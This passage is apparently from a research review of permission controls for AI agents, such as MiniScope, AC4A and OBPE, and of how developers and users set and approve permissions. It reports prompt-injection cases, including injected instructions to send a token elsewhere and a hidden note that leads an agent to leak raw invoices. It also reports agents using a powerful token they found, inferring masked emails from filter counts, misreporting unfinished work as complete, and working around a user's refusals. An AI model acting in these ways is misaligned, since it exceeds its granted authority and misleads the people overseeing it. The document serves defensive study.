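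Suppose a mail service has one scope for reading with 5 methods, one for sending with 2, and one for full access with 12. For an agent that has to read and send, MiniScope's solver picks the first two scopes because they allow 7 methods in total instead of 12. The user can refuse a scope or allow it once, for the session, or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before passing it on.

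The cost counts methods, regardless of how much harm they can do. A scope whose only method empties the mailbox has a lower cost than one with five harmless look-ups, although developers can substitute their own costs. There can also be more than one lowest-cost set. Two scopes may both authorize the call while each also allows something the other doesn't, and *Incomparable Minima* notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this case.

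The MiniScope paper tests its system with the published scopes of ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. A model wrote the requests, and simulated users answered the permission prompts. For comparison, five models chose the scopes themselves. The three commercial models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20% to 34%. Results were worst on services whose scopes overlap a lot. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time.

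In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, four types of user would have had to confirm something on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Real users may behave differently from all four types, especially after seeing many confirmation prompts.

For the shop, MiniScope would stop an agent that only needs to read mail from deleting it. It would not distinguish sending to Alice from sending to Bob, because both need the same scope. Zhu and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover calls to the same tool with different arguments. MiniScope also loses some restrictions that the service offers. Google has separate scopes for reading public events and for reading the user's own, but both allow the same methods, so MiniScope treats them as equal.

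### Translating calls into resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) applies permissions to the resource an agent accesses instead of the method it calls. A permission might be "read June 2026" in a calendar, or "create a booking on flight DL 1847" at a travel site. The same permission applies whether the agent uses the calendar's API or opens the calendar in a browser.

This works only if somebody can say which resources a call touches. The application therefore supplies a function that takes the name and arguments of each call and returns the permissions it requires. If the call needs the set of resources $N$ and the user has granted $G_1, \dots, G_k$ for that type of action, AC4A allows it only if nothing is left over:

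$$N \setminus (G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_k) = \varnothing.$$

Say the user has granted read access to June, and the agent asks for events from June 10 to July 5. If the function works in whole months, the call needs June and July. Subtracting June leaves July, so AC4A blocks the call and shows the user that access to July is missing.

AC4A cannot check the function. In one of Sharma and Grossman's examples, a calendar's function reports that a call needs only January, but the call reads through the middle of February. AC4A then enforces the wrong requirement, and the agent reads two weeks of events that the user never agreed to share.

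The evaluation consists of demonstrations with a tic-tac-toe game, Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Some API endpoints were real, and a model simulated the others. Sharma and Grossman triggered forbidden requests by hand, such as asking for July with permission only for June, and showed that AC4A blocked them. They don't report how often it blocks the calls it should over many tasks, or how many legitimate tasks it causes to fail.

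The shop could express "email only Ana" with a suitable function, since a recipient can be a resource. The refund ceiling is harder to express because AC4A can't yet compare amounts. The shop would have to define "refunds of up to $500" as a separate kind of resource from refunds in general. Sharma and Grossman give checkout under $200 as an example of the same difficulty.

AC4A includes a mapping for Outlook that was written without Microsoft's help, so a service's owner doesn't have to take part. But the paper describes keeping such mappings up to date as the system's main practical weakness, and an outsider gets no warning before Microsoft redesigns a page. In the browser version, the agent can see any part of a page that the mapping doesn't mention, so a redesign could expose private events.

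### A ceiling that the owner writes

Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, a software company, and their design gives the owner of the data a larger part. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, or OBPE, is a layer between the agent and a service. The data's owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can write a second policy for it. If $T_{\text{owner}}$ is the set of exchanges that the owner's policy allows and $T_{\text{both}}$ the set allowed under both, then

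$$T_{\text{both}} \subseteq T_{\text{owner}}.$$

If this layer sat in front of the payment service, an owner's $500 limit would hold regardless of what the agent's developer wrote. The developer could lower the limit to $300 for a new agent but couldn't raise it to $5,000. The payment company could run the layer itself. Otherwise, the shop would have to run it and keep the only key to the payment service behind it.

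OBPE can also change requests and replies. If an agent asks for all the issues in Jira, a tool for tracking work, OBPE can narrow the request to one project before sending it, then remove private fields and mask passwords in the reply before the model reads it. It can also hold a call until a person approves or rejects it.

The published test used simplified copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which is a similar product, rather than any live service. Four models worked on 71 tasks. In the main comparison, every model's prompt included six rules about handling data, and half of the runs also used OBPE.

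| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | Rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did allowed work with no failure or leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The fall from 79.1% to 60.9% isn't a rate of false denials, because Millstone and colleagues chose tasks where the policy was meant to intervene. They expected it to leave the call unchanged in only 5 of the 71. Ten tasks called for a denial and two for a pause, and the agents completed none of these twelve. They completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks where OBPE altered the request or the reply. The shop would have a very different mix of tickets, so neither figure is an estimate of how many would be handled worse.

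Across all the runs with full OBPE, four answers still contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents worked it out from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another run, the agent couldn't read a masked email field but could still filter by it. It asked how many records contained "yara" and how many contained "singh", and inferred the address from the counts.

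The copy of the service also mishandled some queries after OBPE had combined the agent's filter with the policy's. This happened in 116 runs of the main comparison, and in 65 of them the copy returned records under a broader filter than the one it received. Excluding all 116 runs hardly changed the overall result. But an outside service could misread a narrowed query in the same way, and a control that logged only its own request would not reveal the error.

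### When the service may already have acted

Suppose the agent requests a $300 refund for Ana and the payment service doesn't reply in time. An ordinary program would send the same request again with the same identifier, so the service could recognize the duplicate. An agent may instead issue two refunds of $150, or give Ana $300 of store credit through another tool. These are new requests with new identifiers, so if the first refund did go through, Ana gets $600 in total.

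Zhou and Zhang point out that agents differ in this way from the distributed systems that engineers designed such identifiers for. The shop's code could build the identifier from the order number, as with Khan's gate. This would stop the two smaller refunds, but it would also stop a legitimate second refund to Ana, and it would not prevent the store credit.

Revoking the agent's permission doesn't settle the matter either. What it achieves depends on how far the action has got.

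| When the shop revokes the permission | Effect |
|---|---|
| Before the agent sends the refund request | Stops the refund, if something checks the permission at that moment |
| After sending, with no reply yet | Blocks a retry, but the original refund may still go through |
| After the agent has read a customer's record | Stops further reading, but leaves any copies the agent has made |
| After an email has reached the wrong person | Nothing |

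In the second case, the shop's options depend on the payment company. Some services can cancel a request, recognize duplicates or report whether a request went through, but not every service can do all three. A service that recognizes duplicates may still be unable to report whether the refund happened. Until the shop knows, it should count the $300 as spent.

Removing a permission in AC4A also doesn't always remove the access it gave. If a user grants an agent access to October 2026 and later to all of 2026, the agent can still access October after the user removes the first permission. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent that received permission to edit one meeting could later use it to delete another on the same day.

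### Tools that change under the same name

A rule that checks only a tool's name and arguments also misses changes the tool's owner makes to how the tool works. If the mail company starts sending a copy of every message to a new analytics partner, that partner will receive Ana's order history, even though the shop agreed to share it only with the mail company.

Some proposals have the provider sign a numbered version of each tool's definition. The shop could then spot and review a changed definition, but it wouldn't notice if the tool's behavior changed and its definition didn't. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing versions by several kinds of evidence, including the provider's own specifications and the tool's network traffic in tests. The shop could do this for a tool that runs on the shop's own server, but it can't watch the traffic between the mail company and its partners.

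New functions can also be misclassified. In AC4A's tic-tac-toe example, the function that classifies calls treats every call as a read unless its name contains "delete". If a programmer later added a call named `clear_history`, an agent with permission to read all the games could erase them. This is demonstration code, but a busy developer could easily write something similar for a shop.

Many owners also publish too little about their tools' output for a control to detect when it changes. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers had a description of their output format. To remove private fields from the other tools' results, a developer would have to write that description and keep it consistent with the actual output.

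### Access wider than the task

Zhu and colleagues also used their solver to examine nine connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to people's accounts on other services. For each connector, they compared the scopes it requested with the smallest set that would cover its tools. Six of the nine requested more than they needed. The table shows how many methods each set allows.

| Service | ChatGPT requested | ChatGPT needed | Claude requested | Claude needed |
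|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors were presented as read-only, but the scopes they requested would have let them change and delete emails and events. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that let it change and delete files, which also went beyond its stated purpose. Zhu and colleagues don't report that either company's agent misused this access. The data are from December 2025, and both companies may have changed their connectors since.

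The excess access matters because the user approves it once, at the start. If an attacker got the token, or found a way to make the connector call other methods, Gmail would accept a request to delete mail. A control that checked only the connector's own tools would correctly report that they were all read-only, but would miss the excess access.

Agents that log in with a customer's password have the widest access, since the password lets them do almost anything the customer can. On October 13, 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent in, because of the risk to clients and the bank. Hong (2026) reported in the Fortune article *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that the bank blocks outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting in them. A spokesperson said that the bank stops agents that obtain customers'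 credentials when it detects them, and supports data sharing through open banking providers if the customer authorizes it.

Axios reported that some agents reached customer accounts and seemed to go beyond their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, so it is weak evidence of how often it happens. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that other large American banks were also restricting agents by late October.

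JPMorgan's position makes sense because a bank can't tell from a correct password which task the customer set or which policy the agent runs under. The agent's developer may have installed an excellent control, but the bank can't inspect it and would share the consequences if it failed. If the only credential is a password, the bank can either refuse the agent or accept it with nearly all of the customer's authority.

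Scalable Capital, a German bank, offered something in between. In August 2026, it opened its platform to assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The assistants can analyze a portfolio, set up savings plans and place trades, but the user has to approve each trade, and they can't make payments or withdraw money. Because the bank sets these limits on its own platform, they don't depend on how well someone else configured the assistant.

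Meta's personal agent, Muse, can read financial accounts through the data company Plaid. Meta is also developing a protocol called Poppy with Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. An agent would use Poppy to identify itself to a company and obtain the customer's permission. A bank could then distinguish the agent from the customer, which it can't do with a password alone. The bank would still have to decide what each agent may do and check every request against that decision.

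## How do developers and users set permissions in practice?

People limit an agent by writing rules before it starts and by answering its requests for approval while it works. Most research on this covers coding agents or invented scenarios, but the shop's developer and supervisor would have the same two jobs, so the findings give some idea of what to expect from them.

### Rules in a text file

Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where developers describe their project and give the agent instructions in ordinary language. Some of these instructions are security rules. These rules are only advice to the model, but Claude Code can enforce some of them if the developer also sets up a matching permission rule or sandbox restriction.

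*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many written rules could also be applied by a documented Claude Code control. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and kept every line or sentence with a word or phrase like "must", "never" or "do not", for a total of 4,661 candidates. A language model judged whether breaking each one could harm security or privacy and, if so, whether a control could apply the same rule without extra code. It marked 870 candidates as security rules and found a control for 144 of them (16.6%).

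Two security practitioners then labelled 180 of the candidates without seeing the model's answers or each other's. Under the strictest standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including any condition and anyone who has to approve. Only 4.4% of the security rules had such a match. One practitioner had also tried a looser standard, which only required that a control could target the right command, file or website, and got 14.3%. The result depends mostly on the choice of standard, so Yan gives a range of about 4 to 16%.

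A deny rule in Claude Code can enforce "Never run npm publish" by recognizing and blocking that command, which releases a software package to the public. "Never put customer secrets in logs" requires something to recognize a secret and to know that the text is going into a log, and Claude Code's permission rules don't inspect content in this way. A deny rule also doesn't work if the agent may run npm publish only when the team is making a release, because it would block the real releases too.

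A rule without a match may still be enforceable. Yan doesn't count hooks as matches, because the developer has to program them, so the shop's refund ceiling would probably count as unmatched. Developers get no sign of which rules need this extra work. A rule's wording doesn't help them tell, since the model found controls for 23% of rules with "never" and 19% of those with "do not", a difference that could be due to chance.

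Yan's word search also missed many rules. A practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 security rules, of which the search had caught 63 (66.3%). Many of the missed rules were flat statements without any of the search words, and nobody knows whether they have matching controls more or less often than the rules the search caught. Most of the files came from new and little-known projects. Yan also didn't check whether the teams had switched on the matching controls or enforced their rules another way.

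### What a rules file changes

In Uppala's tests, a written list of permitted tools reduced forbidden choices but did not eliminate them. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to measure the effect of a rules file on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small projects with no file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts to test the file by itself.

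Three of the agents also faced four temptations:

- A service refused a request, but a forbidden route would have completed the job.
- The agent's own token didn't work, but a more powerful one lay in a nearby file, along with instructions for a destructive command.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't need.

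In the first three cases, a gate could block forbidden requests before they reached the simulated service. Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without this gate, but a script error kept it on whenever there was either no file or a rules file. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rules file changes how often agents make forbidden requests when the gate is off.

Dhuri could still count attempts to cross, which occurred in 3 of 45 runs without a file and 2 of 45 with the rules file. All five came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked them all. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused them in three. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules helped. The only hint that they did also comes from OpenCode, which used the powerful token in all five runs without a file. With the rules file,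 the token never reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt to use it.

The file had a clearer effect on ordinary work. It contained instructions to do exactly what the task specified and to require a unique key with any request that a program might send twice, to prevent duplicates. The tasks didn't mention such keys. Three agents mostly left them out, but Codex added them and passed 67.7% of Dhuri's hidden tests, down from 99.0% without the file. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete although fewer than half of the tests passed.

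Dhuri wrote the rules, the projects and the tests, and accepts that Codex's reading was defensible. The file told agents to choose the strictest reading when a requirement was unclear. Better wording might have prevented the problem, but someone writing a rules file can't easily predict which line an agent will interpret more strictly than intended.

### What practitioners say about approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 practitioners about the interview findings. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. The interviewees were less confident of their understanding, which almost half described as partial or absent. Many felt sure only about what they could see, such as changed files and logs.

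The 107 respondents who continued to the permission questions gave fairly sensible reasons for approving or refusing.

| Request or situation | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to approve | 98.1% |
| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to approve | 82.2% |
| Access has clear limits | More likely to approve | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to approve | 69.2% |
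| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to approve | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never approve | 61.7% |
| Administrator rights | Would never approve | 56.1% |

They may not apply these standards to every prompt. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of the agent's work.

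Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Suppose the shop's supervisor approves 20 refunds above $500 on a busy afternoon, and the software then offers to approve such refunds automatically. The log looks the same whether she thinks the ceiling is too low or stopped reading the requests after the fifth.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object to that one action or to any solution that needs the password, and a plain "deny" button doesn't let them specify which.

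### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people seeing so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't simply accept whatever it proposes.

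Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's model-based auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

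The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but the people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

Many users avoid some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance. These rules are often very broad. For instance, a rule that approves every Python command lets the agent run almost anything, because the agent can write the Python program itself. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

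*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to reported incidents. Of 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user little idea of what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but the user is approving whatever that script contains. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because they leave out cases where nothing happened.

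### More informative prompts

Even a careful user can approve the wrong thing if the approval prompt describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and nothing in the file name suggests that the file contains raw invoices.

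Each of 80 volunteers received one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt contained | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
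| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, the reader saw a combined statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The statement itself may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, and its uncertainty range included zero.

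Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. The extra 17 seconds is manageable in a study with 12 decisions, but a supervisor might skip the explanation after 50 prompts in a day, which Hossain and colleagues didn't test. It would make sense for the shop to save such prompts for a few consequential requests, such as refunds above the ceiling.

### Letting users write the policy

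Standing rules could spare people most of these decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

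One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote its own policy beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written policy |
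|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The user-written policies blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review, though the second difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing a policy also didn't reliably save people time, because they first had to set the rules.

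The main reason is that most of the rules decided nothing in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, or 81.4%, and each action under such a rule came back to them as a prompt. Let $a$ be the share of overreach actions that "allow" rules let through automatically, $k$ the share that "ask" rules send to the user, and $q$ the share of those that the user approves. The share of overreach that takes effect is then

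$$a + kq.$$

Here $a$ was 6.1%, $k$ was 81.2% and $q$ was 66.8%, so about 60% of the overreach took effect. If these participants had approved 40.3% of prompts, as the first group did, about 39% would have taken effect, almost the same as in that group. The protection was therefore weaker because users approved a larger share of prompts. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that took effect.

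It is unclear why they approved more. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people with a "never" rule for a category didn't see prompts in that category, but this can't explain the whole difference. Of the 35 people with their own policies, 31 were asked about the lounge pass and 19 said yes. If the other four had been asked and had all refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%, compared with 32% in the first group.

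Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action the assigned tasks didn't call for as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Everyone with an "ask" rule who saw that request approved it, and many travelers might welcome such a call. Other choices are harder to explain this way. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve an action they had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

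"Ask" was still a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know what would come up that day. For spending, "never" would have blocked a ride to the airport that the user needed, while "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass. A narrower rule, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might have let people decide in advance. But 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, even though "never" would have blocked only requests that overreached.

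Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the policy group alone. The first wave alone gave a similar result, but it had only 16 people in the policy group. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and people may be stricter when they are.

### Predicting what users would choose

Software could also learn from a person's earlier permission decisions and make later ones for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2025) asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share with various tools, for example when booking a flight or filing taxes. They then built a predictor that combines a language model, given the person's earlier choices, with a method that looks for other people who chose similarly.

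The predictor matched 85.1% of people's choices. It matched 94.4% in the cases where it was most confident, but those were only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, an assistant that acted only when confident would decide about 26, get one or two of them wrong, and leave 74 to the user. Accuracy was 66.9% for new users with no earlier choices and 77.7% for users with a history of one to four questions.

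People in the data agreed to share 69% of the time, so a program that approved every request would have been more accurate than the predictor, which scored 66.9%. That program would have shared everything people wanted to keep private, whereas the predictor wrongly shared 30.6% of it. Accuracy counts wrongly sharing and wrongly withholding equally, but wrongly revealing a passport number is usually worse than asking one unnecessary question.

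The test also left out the hardest answers, the choices to share or refuse just this once. Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up less than half of the total. The test therefore doesn't show how well the predictor would handle the people in Yan's experiment, who mostly chose "ask".

Measuring a predictor's accuracy against users' past choices also treats those choices as correct. All but 3.0% of Wu and colleagues' participants agreed at least once to share data that the task didn't need. When the assistant wrongly requested data that participants believed was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A predictor can score well by repeating such mistakes, and one trained on a tired supervisor's choices would learn to approve nearly everything.

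This study covered only choices about access to data. An assistant can correctly predict whether Ana will share her address without knowing whether she wants a refund or a replacement kettle.

### Who took part

| Study | Participants | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, written rules | None; 481 public files | Text of the files |
| Dhuri | None; four coding agents | Small projects and simulated services |
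| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewed and 115 surveyed software practitioners | Their own accounts of their work |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 1,053 paid testers | Coding in a test environment |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 unpaid volunteers from social media | Simulated requests |
| Yan, user-written policies | 113 US residents outside the software industry | Simulated day |
| Wu and colleagues | 205 paid participants in the US | Invented scenarios |

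None of these studies followed developers enforcing limits in applications they had built and deployed. Salerno and colleagues come closest to studying working developers, but they asked about agents that act on the developer's own machine. That developer knows the project, sees the damage and can often undo it. The shop's developer has to set limits for an agent that handles strangers' tickets, and may hear about a wrong refund weeks later or never.

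Gusto, one of the companies Anthropic describes as using its controls in daily work, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a denial, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the denials were correct. These are again engineers' coding sessions.

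## What would an evaluation with outside developers have to establish?

Suppose the shop installs a control with a $500 refund ceiling, and a month later the payment company's records show that the agent refunded $5,000. The developer may have forgotten to wrap one of the refund tools, or typed an extra zero in the ceiling. The check may have crashed and let the call through. Or somebody may have switched the control back to observe mode and forgotten about it. Each cause needs a different repair, so a study that reported only an overall success rate would be of little use in fixing the problem.

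The claim that a control works in practice combines six narrower claims. A study with outside developers, who had no part in building the control, should test each one separately.

| Claim | Measure |
|---|---|
| Developers can integrate the control | Share of recruited teams whose control blocks a test action in their own application by a deadline, and the hours they spent |
| It covers the actions the application takes | Share of the effects in service and system records that also appear in the control's log |
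| The policy says what the team means | Agreement between the control's decisions and the team's own judgements, on cases the policy's writer hasn't seen |
| It prevents forbidden effects | Forbidden effects per 1,000 tasks, and the share of planted attempts that get through |
| It leaves legitimate work intact | Change in the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and within the policy |
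| Teams keep it on as tools change | Share of teams still enforcing after six months, with new tools covered too |

### Installing the control

Khan connected SoundGate, the gate that holds actions until someone approves them, to six agent frameworks. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript. Each complete test program was about 200 lines long, with 17 to 33 lines specific to the framework. This is good evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on one framework's design. But Khan wrote all of these programs and knew where each tool was. In a real codebase, Khan says, finding all the tools that have effects is "the true integration cost", which the line counts don't include.

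*SkillGuard* (2026) has a similar limit. It enforces permissions on skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents. A developer enables it by registering one command in the agent's hook settings, and its own developers ran it on Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. They also wrote the 171 reference permission entries, an average of 7.4 per skill, and the test software approved every request that a skill had declared. An outside developer would have to write those entries without knowing the system, and a real user would have to answer the requests.

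A study should measure the time from when a team first opens the documentation to when the control denies a test call in the team's own application, such as a $501 refund on a test order. If a team gives up, the study should count that as a failed integration and record why the team gave up.

Some organizations can't ask every team to do this work. According to *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, PayPal already had hundreds of applications in production when it built its gateway, and its engineers ruled out any plan that required every team to update its integration. The gateway now serves more than 12,000 developers. It controls which models they call and how much they spend, while a companion platform controls tools. The gateway is therefore a precedent for deploying controls at this scale, but not for enforcing permissions on actions such as issuing refunds or sending email.

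### Comparing the log with what happened

The control's own log can't show which actions bypassed it. The payment company's list of refunds and the mail company's list of sent messages are independent records of what the agent did. For files and programs on the shop's own server, the operating system can supply the record, and for customer data the database's access log can. Let $S$ be the set of effects in these records and $L$ the set of effects that the control's log lists as allowed. The measured coverage is

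$$\frac{|S \cap L|}{|S|}.$$

The mismatches are as useful as the ratio:

- A refund in the payment company's records with no entry in the log bypassed the control.
- A refund that the log lists as denied but the payment company paid means that the block failed or the agent found another route.
- A refund that the log lists as allowed but the payment company never recorded may have failed on the way.

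If the payment company lists 1,000 refunds and the log has only 970, the other 30 may come from the old accounting script rather than the agent. Giving the agent its own key would distinguish most of its refunds from the script's, but not any that the agent made with the script's key, so somebody still has to explain each of the 30.

This ratio covers only the routes that the agent used during the study, so the researchers should also try one harmless action on every route they can list, as Toyoda and colleagues did with their kernel sensor.

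Even a short trial on an unfamiliar framework can reveal a gap. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tested AgentWarden, a proxy between the agent and its model that removes forbidden tool calls from the model's replies. They ran 20 tasks per model on the agent software OpenClaw, but made only a few spot checks on two other systems, DeepAgents and Hermes. In DeepAgents, commands run through a local shell component returned real files from the computer without producing any tool call for the proxy to inspect, so AgentWarden's log would have shown nothing wrong.

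### Does the policy say what the team means?

To test the policy, two people at the shop could judge a set of tickets before seeing the control's decisions. Some tickets would be real, and others would be written by someone who knows the business but hasn't read the policy. The written ones might include an order paid partly with a gift card. If the two judges disagree on 10% of the tickets, no policy can match both of them on more than 90%, so the study should report how often the judges agree with each other as well as how often the control agrees with them.

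Existing tests tend to compare rules with a document. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026), a model translates prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. On the medical benchmark MedAgentBench, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written specification than hand-coded rules from earlier work. This measures how well the rules match the specification, which may differ from what its owner wants.

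In Jin and colleagues' support-ticket demonstration of Agentao, the policy lets the agent send a reply automatically if the tool call has a confidence value of at least 0.9, which the model itself supplies. A program can enforce this rule exactly, but a manager who wanted the agent to send only replies that were certain to be right may not have meant for the model to grade its own work.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a system that checks agents' tool use against written rules, warns that its rules do not prove that a policy is complete. It calls for scenarios by independent writers, tests that exercise every rule, and mutation tests. In a mutation test, someone breaks a rule on purpose to see whether the test cases catch it. If the shop changes its ceiling from $500 to $5,000 and every test ticket still gets the expected result, no test ticket checks the ceiling.

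Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, applied the same idea to a program that reads an agent system's output and flags plausible but false content. A check counted as useless unless disabling it let through the past incident that had inspired it. The working checks caught all six known cases in the test but none of four cases with new patterns. A shop that writes its policy from last year's complaints should expect something similar, so the test cases need to come from another source.

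The people who write the cases should also work separately from the people who write the policy. Zheng and colleagues did this with models when they tested ActPlane. The model that generated the test runs couldn't see the policy language or the controls, and the agent that translated the rules into policies couldn't see the runs that served as ground truth.

#### Removing one permission at a time

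Judging tickets is a poor way to find unnecessarily broad permissions, because the agent may never use the excess. Permission-minimality testing checks for them directly. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) developed it for the instruction files that coding agents read, which an attacker can use to make an agent upload files or read passwords.

Aletheia first has a model list the permissions that an instruction file calls for. It runs a task with all of them, then runs the same task again from the same starting point with one permission removed. The instruction stays in place, so the agent may still try the action and find it blocked. Write $C$ for the full set-up and $C^{-p}$ for the one without permission $p$, with $A(\cdot)$ for the access that each allows. Aletheia calls $p$ unnecessary for the task if both runs pass the same tests and the removal really reduced access:

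$$A(C^{-p}) \subsetneq A(C).$$

That condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent may read a whole folder, removing its permission to read one file in that folder does not change what it can read, so a second successful run proves nothing. Testing a file that lists $n$ permissions takes $n+1$ runs.

Suppose the shop's agent is handling a kettle ticket and may read the customer's record, search past complaints, issue a refund and send an email. The shop could test whether the agent needs the complaint search by removing that permission and running the ticket again. If the agent still resolves the ticket correctly, the permission was unnecessary for this ticket. If it fails, the permission may still be unnecessary, since the agent may just have chosen a bad plan. Testing permissions one at a time also doesn't show which ones can be removed together. If two tools can each look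 up an order, the agent can lose either one but still needs the other.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per harmless file. But every file was tested on the same task, renaming a function, and with only one model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function doesn't involve uploading files or reading passwords, so the malicious requests were easy to spot. A request for database access in a harmless file might look suspicious too, even though other work on the project needs it. In a study with outside developers, each team would have to supply a range of its ordinary tasks, and the researchers would ask about any permission that none of the tasks needed.

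### Preventing harm without preventing work

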